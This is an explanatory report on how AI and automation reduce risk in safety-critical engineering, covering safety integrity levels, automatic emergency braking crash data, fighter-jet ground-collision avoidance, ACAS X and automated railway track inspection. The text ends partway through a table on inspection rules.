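# Using AI to reduce risk in engineering, infrastructure and product design: what works, what assurance it needs, and how it fails

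## What do safety engineers mean by risk reduction, and what part can AI play in it?

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from injuring people or damaging their surroundings. By risk reduction, safety engineers mean estimating how much risk a system carries, comparing it with the risk people are prepared to tolerate, and adding protective measures until the estimate falls below that limit. They do not aim for zero risk, because no working machine can achieve it. Artificial intelligence (AI), in the form of software trained on examples, is now used to recognise pedestrians for a car's brakes, search pictures of railway track for cracks, suggest hazards to design teams and monitor building sites for workers without helmets. The consequences of a software error differ greatly between these uses, and the older vocabulary of safety engineering helps to distinguish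 them.

### Hazards, risk and the order of preference

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a person standing in a robot's path. Harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. In *Functional Safety*, a university textbook chapter, Lundteigen (2026) gives the example of a washing machine, where the hazards are the rotating drum and the water. Neither hurts anyone while the door stays shut, but opening it mid-cycle can cause anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

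Risk combines how often engineers expect a harm to occur with how severe it would be. This puts very different dangers on one scale. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, gives the examples of a reactor meltdown, which is rare and catastrophic, and a car crash, which is common and usually far less severe. How much risk is tolerable is a social decision that varies with the setting. The same aircraft may carry more risk in military service than an airline could accept. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. She adds that such limits are hard to set because any figure above zero implies that some harm is acceptable.

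Risk reduction has an accepted order. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is a technical report from the two main international standards bodies. It puts a design that is safe in itself first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

Removing a hazard ranks first because a hazard that is gone cannot hurt anyone, whatever else breaks. A factory that replaces a flammable solvent with water no longer has to install, test or repair a fire detector for that solvent. A guard leaves the hazard in place and protects people only while the guard works, and guards wear out or staff in a hurry bypass them. A warning is weaker still, because the person has to notice it, understand it and act on it in time on every occasion. On the washing machine, a lock that holds the door shut while the drum turns is better than a sticker telling people not to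 open it.

TR 5469 is about the second step. ISO/IEC offer no method for using AI to design a hazard away or to inform users.

### Safety functions and layers of protection

A safety function is an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. An electronic safety function normally needs a sensor to detect the hazard, logic to decide, and a device such as a valve or a brake to act, and all three have to work.

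Engineers seldom rely on one such function alone. DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a study of the petroleum sector, explains that Norway's rules for the industry are based on the idea that failures and accident situations will occur however good the design, and that barriers must then bring them under control. Several barriers against the same accident are called layers of protection.

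Lundteigen gives the example of a tank that separates gas from liquid. An ordinary control system regulates the pressure. About once a year, a valve on the outlet closes when it should not, and the pressure climbs. The first layer of protection is a pressure sensor wired to a safety computer, which shuts the inlet valve and may fail once in 100 demands. The second is a mechanical relief valve, which may fail once in 10. They fail together once in 1,000 demands, so the tank exceeds its pressure limit about once in 1,000 years.

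That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables two or more protections at once. For example, if the sensor and the relief valve shared a connecting pipe and the pipe blocked, the second layer would add nothing. The relief valve is valuable partly because it contains no electronics, so a software fault can't disable it. Analysts also limit how much risk reduction they credit to the ordinary control system. In Lundteigen's account, the limit is tenfold, and the system gets no credit if it caused the problem.

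### Safety integrity levels

The more risk a safety function must remove, the more dependable it has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, defines four levels of dependability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a function needed less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

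| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of running. The National Academies suggest traffic lights at a junction as a possible SIL 1 system, and the computers that steer a fly-by-wire aircraft as SIL 4. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run anything that dependable, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

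The arithmetic that leads to a level is short. Suppose engineers expect a certain accident 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, if nothing prevents it. Suppose the tolerable rate is 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years. The required reduction is

0.1 ÷ 0.0002 = 500 times.

If a single safety function has to supply all of it, that function may fail at most once in 500 demands:

1 ÷ 500 = 0.002.

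A permitted probability of failure of 0.002 lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function needs SIL 2. If an independent relief valve already cuts the accident rate by a factor of 10, the electronic function only has to supply the remaining factor of 50. Its permitted probability of failure then rises to 0.02, so SIL 1 is enough.

Calculations for real cases usually include the chance that a failure hurts someone. In an exercise from O'Reilly's *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, a process fails 0.05 times a year and one failure in ten kills a person. The tolerable rate of deaths is 10⁻⁵ a year, so the tolerable rate of failures is ten times that, 10⁻⁴ a year. Dividing 10⁻⁴ by 0.05 gives 0.002 again, which corresponds to SIL 2.

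Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a design mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers call these systematic failures, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), one part of the standard, states that their probability cannot in general be quantified. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how people specify, build and check the system, which are stricter at higher SILs. A manufacturer who meets all of them may claim the target figure. For software, then, a SIL largely describes how people developed it, which makes SILs awkward to apply to AI because people develop AI differently.

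### What a learned component is

Much of the automation that protects people uses no machine learning. Before the 1980s, safety systems ran on simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety work. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was harder to understand and verify than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that changes could introduce new ones. The industry responded with the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, lists anti-lock brakes, airbags and emergency stops among automated safety systems, and all of these can work on hand-written logic. For example, a person can write a rule that closes a valve when the pressure passes a set limit. An inspector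 can read that rule and test it on either side of the limit.

Computed optimisation is different again, although people often call it AI. Software that schedules power stations may solve equations for the whole network to find the cheapest combination of outputs that keeps every power line within its limits. Nobody could guess the answer by eye, but engineers wrote the equations and the limits and can check any answer against them.

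A learned component is software whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. To make a pedestrian detector, they collect many pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. A training program then gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the "loss", a score of the model's errors on those pictures. The errors include missing a person, taking a person for something else, and putting the person in the wrong place. Training is therefore a kind of optimisation whose goal is agreement with the examples.

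As a result, an AI system may make errors and is hard to check. The National Academies point out that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even a model with no errors on its training pictures may make errors on new ones. Lundteigen writes that an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, which makes it vaguer than a conventional one, and that reviewers cannot go through the code in the usual way. Both points are among her reasons why the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI.

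The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while the most critical subsystems are meant to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures errors per picture and the second measures failures over time. A car's camera also captures the same pedestrian in many frames, so missing the person in one frame need not matter. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, and a model that misses a person in one will often miss the same person in the next. The gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest, but it is still very large.

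### Four roles for AI

ISO/IEC distinguish three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet. (They also grade uses by type of technology and by how directly the AI affects safety.)

AI can work inside the safety function, as when a car brakes automatically because a neural network, a common type of learned model, has detected a pedestrian in the camera image. If the network misses the pedestrian and no other sensor catches the mistake, the function has failed on demand, so the network's errors count directly towards the SIL figure. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, advise against this role where conventional technology would do. They suggest radar or laser ranging with simple rules for collision avoidance, and a cable under the road surface that sensors on the car can follow for lane keeping. The second suggestion shows the limits of their advice, since it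 would require a cable under every road. A learned component is easier to justify inside a safety function when simpler sensors cannot detect the hazard. The IET also allows that an occasional wrong decision may be acceptable where AI can detect serious threats that nothing could detect before, though perhaps not where the consequences are severe.

Alternatively, AI can run the equipment while a conventional function guards against accidents. In Winther and Fredriksen's example of adaptive cruise control, a learned system sets the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and a separate rule-based function brakes if there is a risk of collision. A mistake by the AI then normally causes some unwanted braking, which they class as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

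This is mostly right, but IET point out that an AI system may increase the number of times the guard has to act, and each of those is another chance for the guard to fail. In the earlier example, 0.1 demands a year and a failure probability of 0.002 give an accident rate of 0.0002 a year, exactly the tolerable figure. If a new AI controller pushes the plant towards danger once every two years, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 a year, five times what is tolerable, even though the safety function has not changed. Engineers who rely on a guard therefore need to know roughly how often the AI errs, though they do not have to prove that it never does. Winther and Fredriksen's own design has a monitor that can hand control back to the older controller, which would keep the number of demands down.

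The third role is helping engineers with design. Lundteigen used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to help expand a one-line requirement that the software shut down a reactor on high pressure into a more detailed specification of the sensor inputs, shutdown logic and valve commands. Because the assistant has no part in running the plant, its mistakes can hurt someone only if the design's reviewers miss them. But a mistake they miss becomes a systematic failure, present in every copy of the system.

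AI can also check whether people obey safety rules, a role missing from ISO/IEC's list, which is concerned with equipment. For instance, a camera system on a building site can detect a worker without a helmet and alert the supervisor. The hazard itself doesn't change, and the system reduces risk only if the worker then puts a helmet on, so it ranks close to warnings in the order of preference. It can also wrongly flag a worker who was following the rules.

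In each of these roles, somebody has to decide whether the system can be relied on. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that explains why the system is safe enough. Winther and Fredriksen explain that the evidence needed depends on the AI's role: if safety depends on the AI, the evidence must cover the AI itself, and if a conventional function keeps the system safe, the evidence must cover that function and its independence from the AI.

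## How well do automatic protections in cars and aircraft work?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), probably the most familiar use of AI in a safety function, warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. About 90 percent of new cars in the United States have some form of it, according to a figure from the federal regulator cited in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). AEB works well against cars ahead but much less well against pedestrians, especially at night. Some aircraft also have protections that act in the last seconds before an impact, but these use stored maps and calculated trajectories rather than learned models.

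### How automatic emergency braking works

Most automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems use a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing, but gives little information about what the object is. A learned model usually detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the camera's images. The software then tracks each object from one image to the next and estimates whether its path will cross the car's. It needs this estimate because a pedestrian who is safe walking along the pavement may be in danger after stepping off the kerb.

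For anything in the car's path, the software calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 40 km/h (25 mph) covers 11.1 metres a second, so a pedestrian 22 metres ahead is two seconds away:

22 ÷ 11.1 = 2.0 seconds.

If that time falls below a set limit, the car warns the driver. If it keeps falling and the driver does nothing, the car brakes. AAA, the American motoring association, drove four models at a moving dummy on a test track for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). At night, the Toyota Camry warned the driver 22 metres from the dummy on average and started braking at 13 metres.

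The brakes need enough room to work. On a dry road a car can lose speed at about 9.8 metres per second every second, or 1 g. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice that figure:

11.1² ÷ (2 × 9.8) = 6.3 metres.

If a car travelling at 40 km/h starts braking when an object is closer than its stopping distance, it can soften the collision but not prevent it. In one of AAA's night runs, a Honda Accord started braking 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. At 100 km/h the stopping distance is about 39 metres, so the software must start braking much earlier, when the object is smaller in the camera image and its path is harder to predict.

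### Missed hazards and false activations

A learned model gives each possible pedestrian a score, and engineers choose the threshold score at which the car brakes. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes and a shadow on the road both score 0.4. The car brakes for both if the threshold is 0.3 and for neither if it is 0.5. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false activations, in which a protection acts when there is no hazard. Raising it does the opposite. A better sensor or model can reduce both kinds of error.

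False activations are hard to limit because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car passes a million harmless signs, shadows and parked vehicles for each real emergency. A system that mistakes only one in 100,000 of these for an emergency would still brake falsely ten times for every real one.

Engineers can require both the camera and the radar to detect a hazard before the car brakes. This prevents many false activations, but the car then won't brake for any hazard that either sensor misses. Engineers can also set the car to warn early and brake late, since an unnecessary beep does much less harm than unnecessary braking.

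In AAA's night tests, the Tesla Model 3 warned the driver about 25 metres from the dummy but did not apply the emergency brakes until about 3 metres. It avoided the dummy in four runs out of five, each time with less than half a metre to spare. This was partly because AAA's drivers took their foot off the accelerator within half a second of the warning, which makes an electric car slow down through its motor. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla never applied its emergency brakes. Lifting the foot was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs, and in the other two the car hit it at about 26 km/h. A driver who ignored the warning would presumably have done worse.

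False braking is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars in 2021 after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking in some of them. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigations into complaints of sudden braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and by Honda's Accord and CR-V. Complaints can show that a problem exists, but not how often it happens per mile, because most drivers never file one.

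### What crash records show

The largest studies of automatic emergency braking (AEB) on public roads come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for analysis by MITRE, a non-profit research company. For the PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), MITRE matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

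The records don't include how far each car had travelled, so PARTS could not work out crashes per mile. It compared two kinds of crash instead. AEB may stop a car from running into the one ahead, but it should make little difference to how often other drivers run into the back of that car. The number of cars struck from behind can therefore stand in for the amount of driving. With the study's raw counts, the calculation is:

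- cars with AEB: 115,248 striking ÷ 364,432 struck = 0.316
- cars without AEB: 467,649 striking ÷ 618,350 struck = 0.756
- 0.316 ÷ 0.756 = 0.42

PARTS estimated that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces front-to-rear crashes by 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50, after adjusting for model year, the driver's age, weather, speed limits and other factors. The unadjusted figure was 58 percent, but cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons too. The systems have also improved, with the reduction rising from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models.

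Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents roughly half of the crashes it is meant to prevent. This is a large benefit because such crashes are common, but it is a modest level of dependability by the standards of industrial safety functions, where even a SIL 1 function may fail no more than once in ten demands. AEB is still worth having because it backs up the driver, who brakes in time in most emergencies.

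*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, November 2025) uses the same vehicles and groups the crashes by the most severe injury in each. It also covers frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists. For those, the top row of the table counts only crashes with at least a possible injury, because people often don't report the others to the police.

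| Crashes counted | Fewer front-to-rear crashes | Fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 8.5% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 7.9% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 10.0% |

The 55.3 percent mostly reflects crashes with minor injuries, which make up nearly 90 percent of the crashes in that row. The effect on fatal and serious crashes is smaller, and PARTS suggests that many of these involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to deal with. PARTS could not separate crashes that AEB prevented from crashes it made less severe, and there were too few deaths to analyse on their own.

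Comparing cars with and without AEB has other limits. The records show whether each car was built with AEB, but not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had turned it off, the figures understate the benefit of a working system. But people who choose cars with AEB may also drive more carefully, which could make the system look more effective than it is, and PARTS had no measure of driving style. A randomised trial would settle the matter, but it is too late to run one in the United States because nearly every new car there now has AEB.

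The method is also poor at detecting harm from false braking. If a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the method counts the crash as a sign of more driving. A rise in such crashes among cars with AEB would therefore make AEB look better than it is. PARTS argues that being struck from behind is unrelated to AEB, and cites studies that used actual mileage. Those studies make a large error unlikely, but the 49 percent figure is not evidence that false braking is rare.

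The studies also do not show how much of the benefit comes from machine learning. PARTS grouped all AEB systems together, whether they used a camera alone or a camera with radar, and did not compare machine-learned software with hand-written software.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was less effective in the dark, in rain, on bends and in full-size pickups, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a heavy truck. Models that failed NHTSA's track tests prevented fewer crashes on the road than AEB-equipped cars in general, which is some evidence that the tests measure something useful.

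### Pedestrians and darkness

The estimate for crashes involving people outside vehicles is much less certain than the one for cars. In its main study, PARTS found 9 percent fewer of these crashes, with an interval of 3 to 14 percent. The raw counts give a reduction of about 26 percent, so the adjustments removed nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect, and a small mistake in them could noticeably change the estimate.

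The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has a higher figure. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes overall, but a negligible effect on dark roads. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, which may account for part of the difference. PARTS found no sign that lighting changed the result for pedestrians, but it had few such crashes, so this is weak evidence against IIHS's finding.

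Darkness matters because about 77 percent of the 7,318 pedestrians killed on US roads in 2023 died at night. In 2019, AAA tested four car models with a pedestrian dummy, and none warned or braked in any of 16 night runs. AAA repeated the test in 2025 with newer versions of the same four models, at 40 km/h, on low-beam headlights and without street lighting. In some runs, the dummy wore the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. The table shows how many runs out of five ended without a collision.

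| Model | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

Going from none to 12 out of 20 is real progress. The remaining failures seem to come largely from late detection. During the day, the Accord warned its driver when it was about 18 metres from the dummy, but at night it warned at 11 metres or less, or not at all.

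High-visibility clothing made little difference to the totals, but the Accord never detected the dummy wearing it at night. With ordinary clothes, it detected the dummy in three of five night runs. Five runs are too few to be sure about a single model, because even if clothing had no effect, all three detections would fall in the runs with ordinary clothes about one time in 12 by chance.

IIHS's tests make chance a less likely explanation. IIHS drove three 2023 models at a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, arranged much like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down, even with extra lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in all but one run with the strips, and in that run it slowed by more than 80 percent. IIHS does not know why the Honda and the Mazda failed, but suspects that the moving strips confused their sensors.

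One possible reason is that manufacturers develop their systems with the official tests in mind. In IIHS's standard test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*, Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive research, says that carmakers are getting better at passing the standard tests, but that performance drops outside them. AAA's own test was lenient on speed, because it was driven at 25 mph, while more than 80 percent of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 were on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.

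### The US braking rule

American carmakers began fitting automatic emergency braking (AEB) widely under a voluntary agreement in 2016, when 20 manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA that at least 95 percent of their new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds would have it. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), all 20 have now done so. The standard was low. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph before impact in a single test at either 12 or 25 mph, so it could pass the 25 mph test and still hit the target. Many current models do much better.

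In 2021, Congress told NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for automatic emergency braking and require it on all new passenger vehicles, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The final rule, published in May 2024, requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians both by day and in the dark. The brakes must also activate at higher speeds, where a full stop may be impossible, up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

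The 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking set a deadline of 1 September 2029. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication. NHTSA says that the technology has not advanced as fast as it expected, and that in preliminary tests 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. The final text of the 2024 rule already includes a test for false activation.

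The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension "an unnecessary delay". It points out that manufacturers already had more than five years, that most new cars have AEB in some form, and that NHTSA expects the rule to save hundreds of lives a year.

AAA's results support the regulator's description of the technology, since the Accord and the Malibu often failed at night at only 25 mph. They give less support to the delay, because the Camry passed every run. Some manufacturers evidently do better than others at that speed, and a deadline puts pressure on those that lag behind. The risk of false braking is a better reason for caution. To avoid a collision at 62 mph, a car has to start braking about six times as far away as at 25 mph, using less certain information. But without figures on how often cars brake falsely now, it is hard to judge how long a delay the problem justifies.

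### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. This kind of accident accounts for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the American F-16. Amy Burns, who ran a programme to prevent such accidents at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems over the years without any change in the accident rate per flight hour.

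The warnings failed partly because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. They also tended to sound too early, when pilots were flying low on purpose, so pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off. Cars show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. PARTS found that lane-departure warnings alone had no statistically significant effect on crashes where a car ran off the road, while cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5 percent fewer of these crashes. The ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

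Burns's team concluded that a new system had to take control by itself and be "nuisance free". The result, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It has no learned component. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. The computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map, then calculates a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment. When that path is about to touch the profile, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back. The pilot can override it.

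Auto GCAS avoids nuisance activations mainly through its timing. Test pilots who flew at the ground from many angles did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who is awake and in control will almost always pull up before then, so an activation nearly always means a real emergency. This timing lets the system avoid most of the trade-off between missed hazards and false activations.

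AEB has no such clear gap. At 100 km/h, a car must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact to stop short of a stationary vehicle, and a driver who is about to change lanes may still be heading straight for it at that point. The ground is also easier to avoid than traffic because it doesn't move and is mapped in advance, though ground-collision protection can be no better than its map and navigation.

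AFRL credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. The latest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, comes from *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The number of pilots can exceed the number of aircraft because some F-16s carry two people.

Unlike PARTS's percentages, a count of saves has no comparison group, and some of the pilots might have recovered without help. Both organisations also have an interest in a high number. But individual cases can be very persuasive. In one, a student pilot passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and the cockpit display recorded the aircraft diving towards the ground and then levelling itself as the student came round. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the versions of the F-16 that first received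 it.

Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent, because the hazard moves and both aircraft may take evasive action. AFRL has developed a system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions, in which aircraft exchange their positions and coordinate their manoeuvres. It worked in flight tests in 2017, but AFRL later reported that the air force could not yet put it into service because there was no suitable encrypted data link.

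### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The established version, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and adjusted over many years. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses computer optimisation instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored its development, much of it at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

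Engineers describe an encounter with a few numbers, including the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they come close horizontally, and any advice already given. They model how likely each aircraft is to manoeuvre in various ways. They also assign a penalty to every outcome, with an enormous penalty for a collision, a small one for an alert, and a somewhat larger one for reversing earlier advice. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates which advice has the lowest expected penalty for every combination of numbers.

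Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and an alert costs 1. Early in an encounter, staying silent for another second might carry a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, even allowing for advice that could still come later. The expected cost of silence is then 0.1, less than the cost of an alert, so the system stays silent. Some seconds later, the risk might be 1 in 1,000 with silence and 1 in 20,000 with an instruction to climb:

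- silence: 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10
- climb: 1 + 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5

The system now tells the pilot to climb. Computers on the ground do all the heavy calculation and store the results in a large table. In the air, the equipment estimates the current situation about once a second, allows for errors in its sensors, and looks up the advice with the lowest expected penalty. Researchers have also trained neural networks to stand in for the table, but the table itself is not learned.

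ACAS X has to balance missed hazards against false activations, as a car's automatic brakes do, but its engineers have written the trade-off down as a number that others can inspect and dispute. Setting the penalty for an alert too low would produce the kind of nuisance warnings that F-16 pilots learned to ignore. The optimisation also depends on the accuracy of its model. If pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, advice that is optimal in the model may come too late.

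## Where has AI become routine in infrastructure and industry?

Railways, utilities and factories mostly use AI to look for early signs of trouble, such as a damaged rail fastening, smoke or a bearing that has begun to vibrate. A track engineer usually has hours or days to check an alarm before acting on it, whereas a car's emergency brakes must work within a second or two. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than unnecessary emergency braking, although a missed defect can still cause a fatal accident.

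| What the software does | Typical uses | Stage | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches images for defects or smoke | Wildfire cameras, railway track, trees near power lines | Routine for wildfires in the western US, growing elsewhere | A person checks the image or the site |
| Flags unusual sensor readings | Leaks, bridges, rotating machinery | Growing | An engineer investigates |
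| Forecasts load or failure | Electricity demand, worn parts | Routine for demand, growing for failures | A planner schedules power stations or repairs |
| Stops a machine | Industrial robots | Routine with conventional sensors, early for learned ones | The machine stops at once |

### Automated track inspection

Railway track is the best-documented case, and most of its automated inspection does not involve AI. The main tool is a track geometry measurement system, which uses optical and inertial sensors to measure how far apart the rails are, how straight and level they run, and how much higher one is than the other. Software compares the measurements with fixed limits. Railways can mount the sensors on an ordinary freight train and measure the track as it runs. Every large and medium-sized US railroad uses some form of this system, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track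 Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule from the national rail safety regulator.

Machine learning is more useful for recognising objects. Geometry measurements do not reveal a missing fastener, so some railroads also photograph the track and use learned models to search the images for damaged parts. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, stated that such newer systems were not yet proven to be as accurate or reliable as visual inspection, and that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by federal rules. Image recognition has improved since then, but the regulator's later decisions still rest on geometry measurement, and image data is optional. The American argument over machines replacing track inspectors is therefore mainly about sensors and fixed limits,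 though a learned system would raise the same question.

Between 2018 and 2022, six of the largest railroads tested measuring track geometry more often and, in some cases, sending inspectors out less. MxV Rail, the research arm of the railroads' trade association, analysed the results. On the test routes, defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles and track-caused derailments on main lines fell from 11 to 3 a year, according to the Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, which argues for wider use of automated inspection.

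These are before-and-after figures from an interested party, and the derailment counts are small. They are also weak evidence about the effect of removing inspectors. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) notes that several of the railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during the tests, so much of the improvement may have come from adding machine inspections.

Railroads and unions give very different figures for the share of track defects that automated inspection can find. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* cites a statement by BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, that automated systems found 99.5 percent of its geometry defects in 2019. BMWED, the track workers' union, says automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects. Both figures may be right, because BNSF counted only geometry defects,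 while the union also counted faulty fasteners, ties and ballast (the crushed stone under the track).

The union's summary of one set of BNSF records shows how the work divides. Inspectors found 7,142 defects, of which 156 concerned geometry, and automated systems found 719. If all 719 were geometry defects and nobody counted the same defect twice, the machines' share of the geometry defects was

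719 ÷ (719 + 156) = 82 percent.

They found almost none of the rest. The more serious geometry defects show the opposite pattern. US rules sort track into classes, each with its own speed limit. Inspectors found at least 42 defects bad enough to lower a stretch of track by two or more classes, and the automated systems found 10. One possible reason is that inspectors cover the track far more often, so they have more chances to catch a defect soon after it appears.

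A fatal derailment near Joplin, Montana, in September 2021 shows how fast that can happen. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that BNSF's geometry cars had measured the curve five times that summer, most recently on 1 September, without recording a defect. An inspector drove over it two days before the accident and noted nothing wrong. On the day of the accident, video from passing trains indicated that the rails had shifted sideways by less than an inch at 1:30 p.m. and by about 2.9 inches, give or take an inch, at 1:42 p.m. An Amtrak passenger train reached the spot at 3:47 p.m.

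A weekly visit or monthly measurement is unlikely to catch a shift that appears two hours before an accident. But the track was also sinking 2 to 3 inches under passing trains, which an inspector on foot might have noticed earlier. Human inspection has weaknesses too. The inspector responsible for the line had worked more than 57 hours in four days. The NTSB believes automated inspection should supplement physical inspection, not replace it.

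### How far US railroads may cut visual inspections

US federal rules generally require railroads to inspect track visually twice a week on faster main lines. In 2021 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let BNSF inspect visually less often on 4,635 miles of its Chicago to Los Angeles route, in return for more measurement of track geometry. It refused Norfolk Southern a similar arrangement in 2022. An advisory group of railroads, unions and others met 11 times to find a common position and gave up in October 2023. A year later, the FRA proposed requiring geometry measurement at least three times a year, but described it as "not a substitute" for visual inspection.

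The railroads' trade association then asked for a much larger reduction, and in December 2025 the regulator granted part of it for five years.

| | Railroads' request | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
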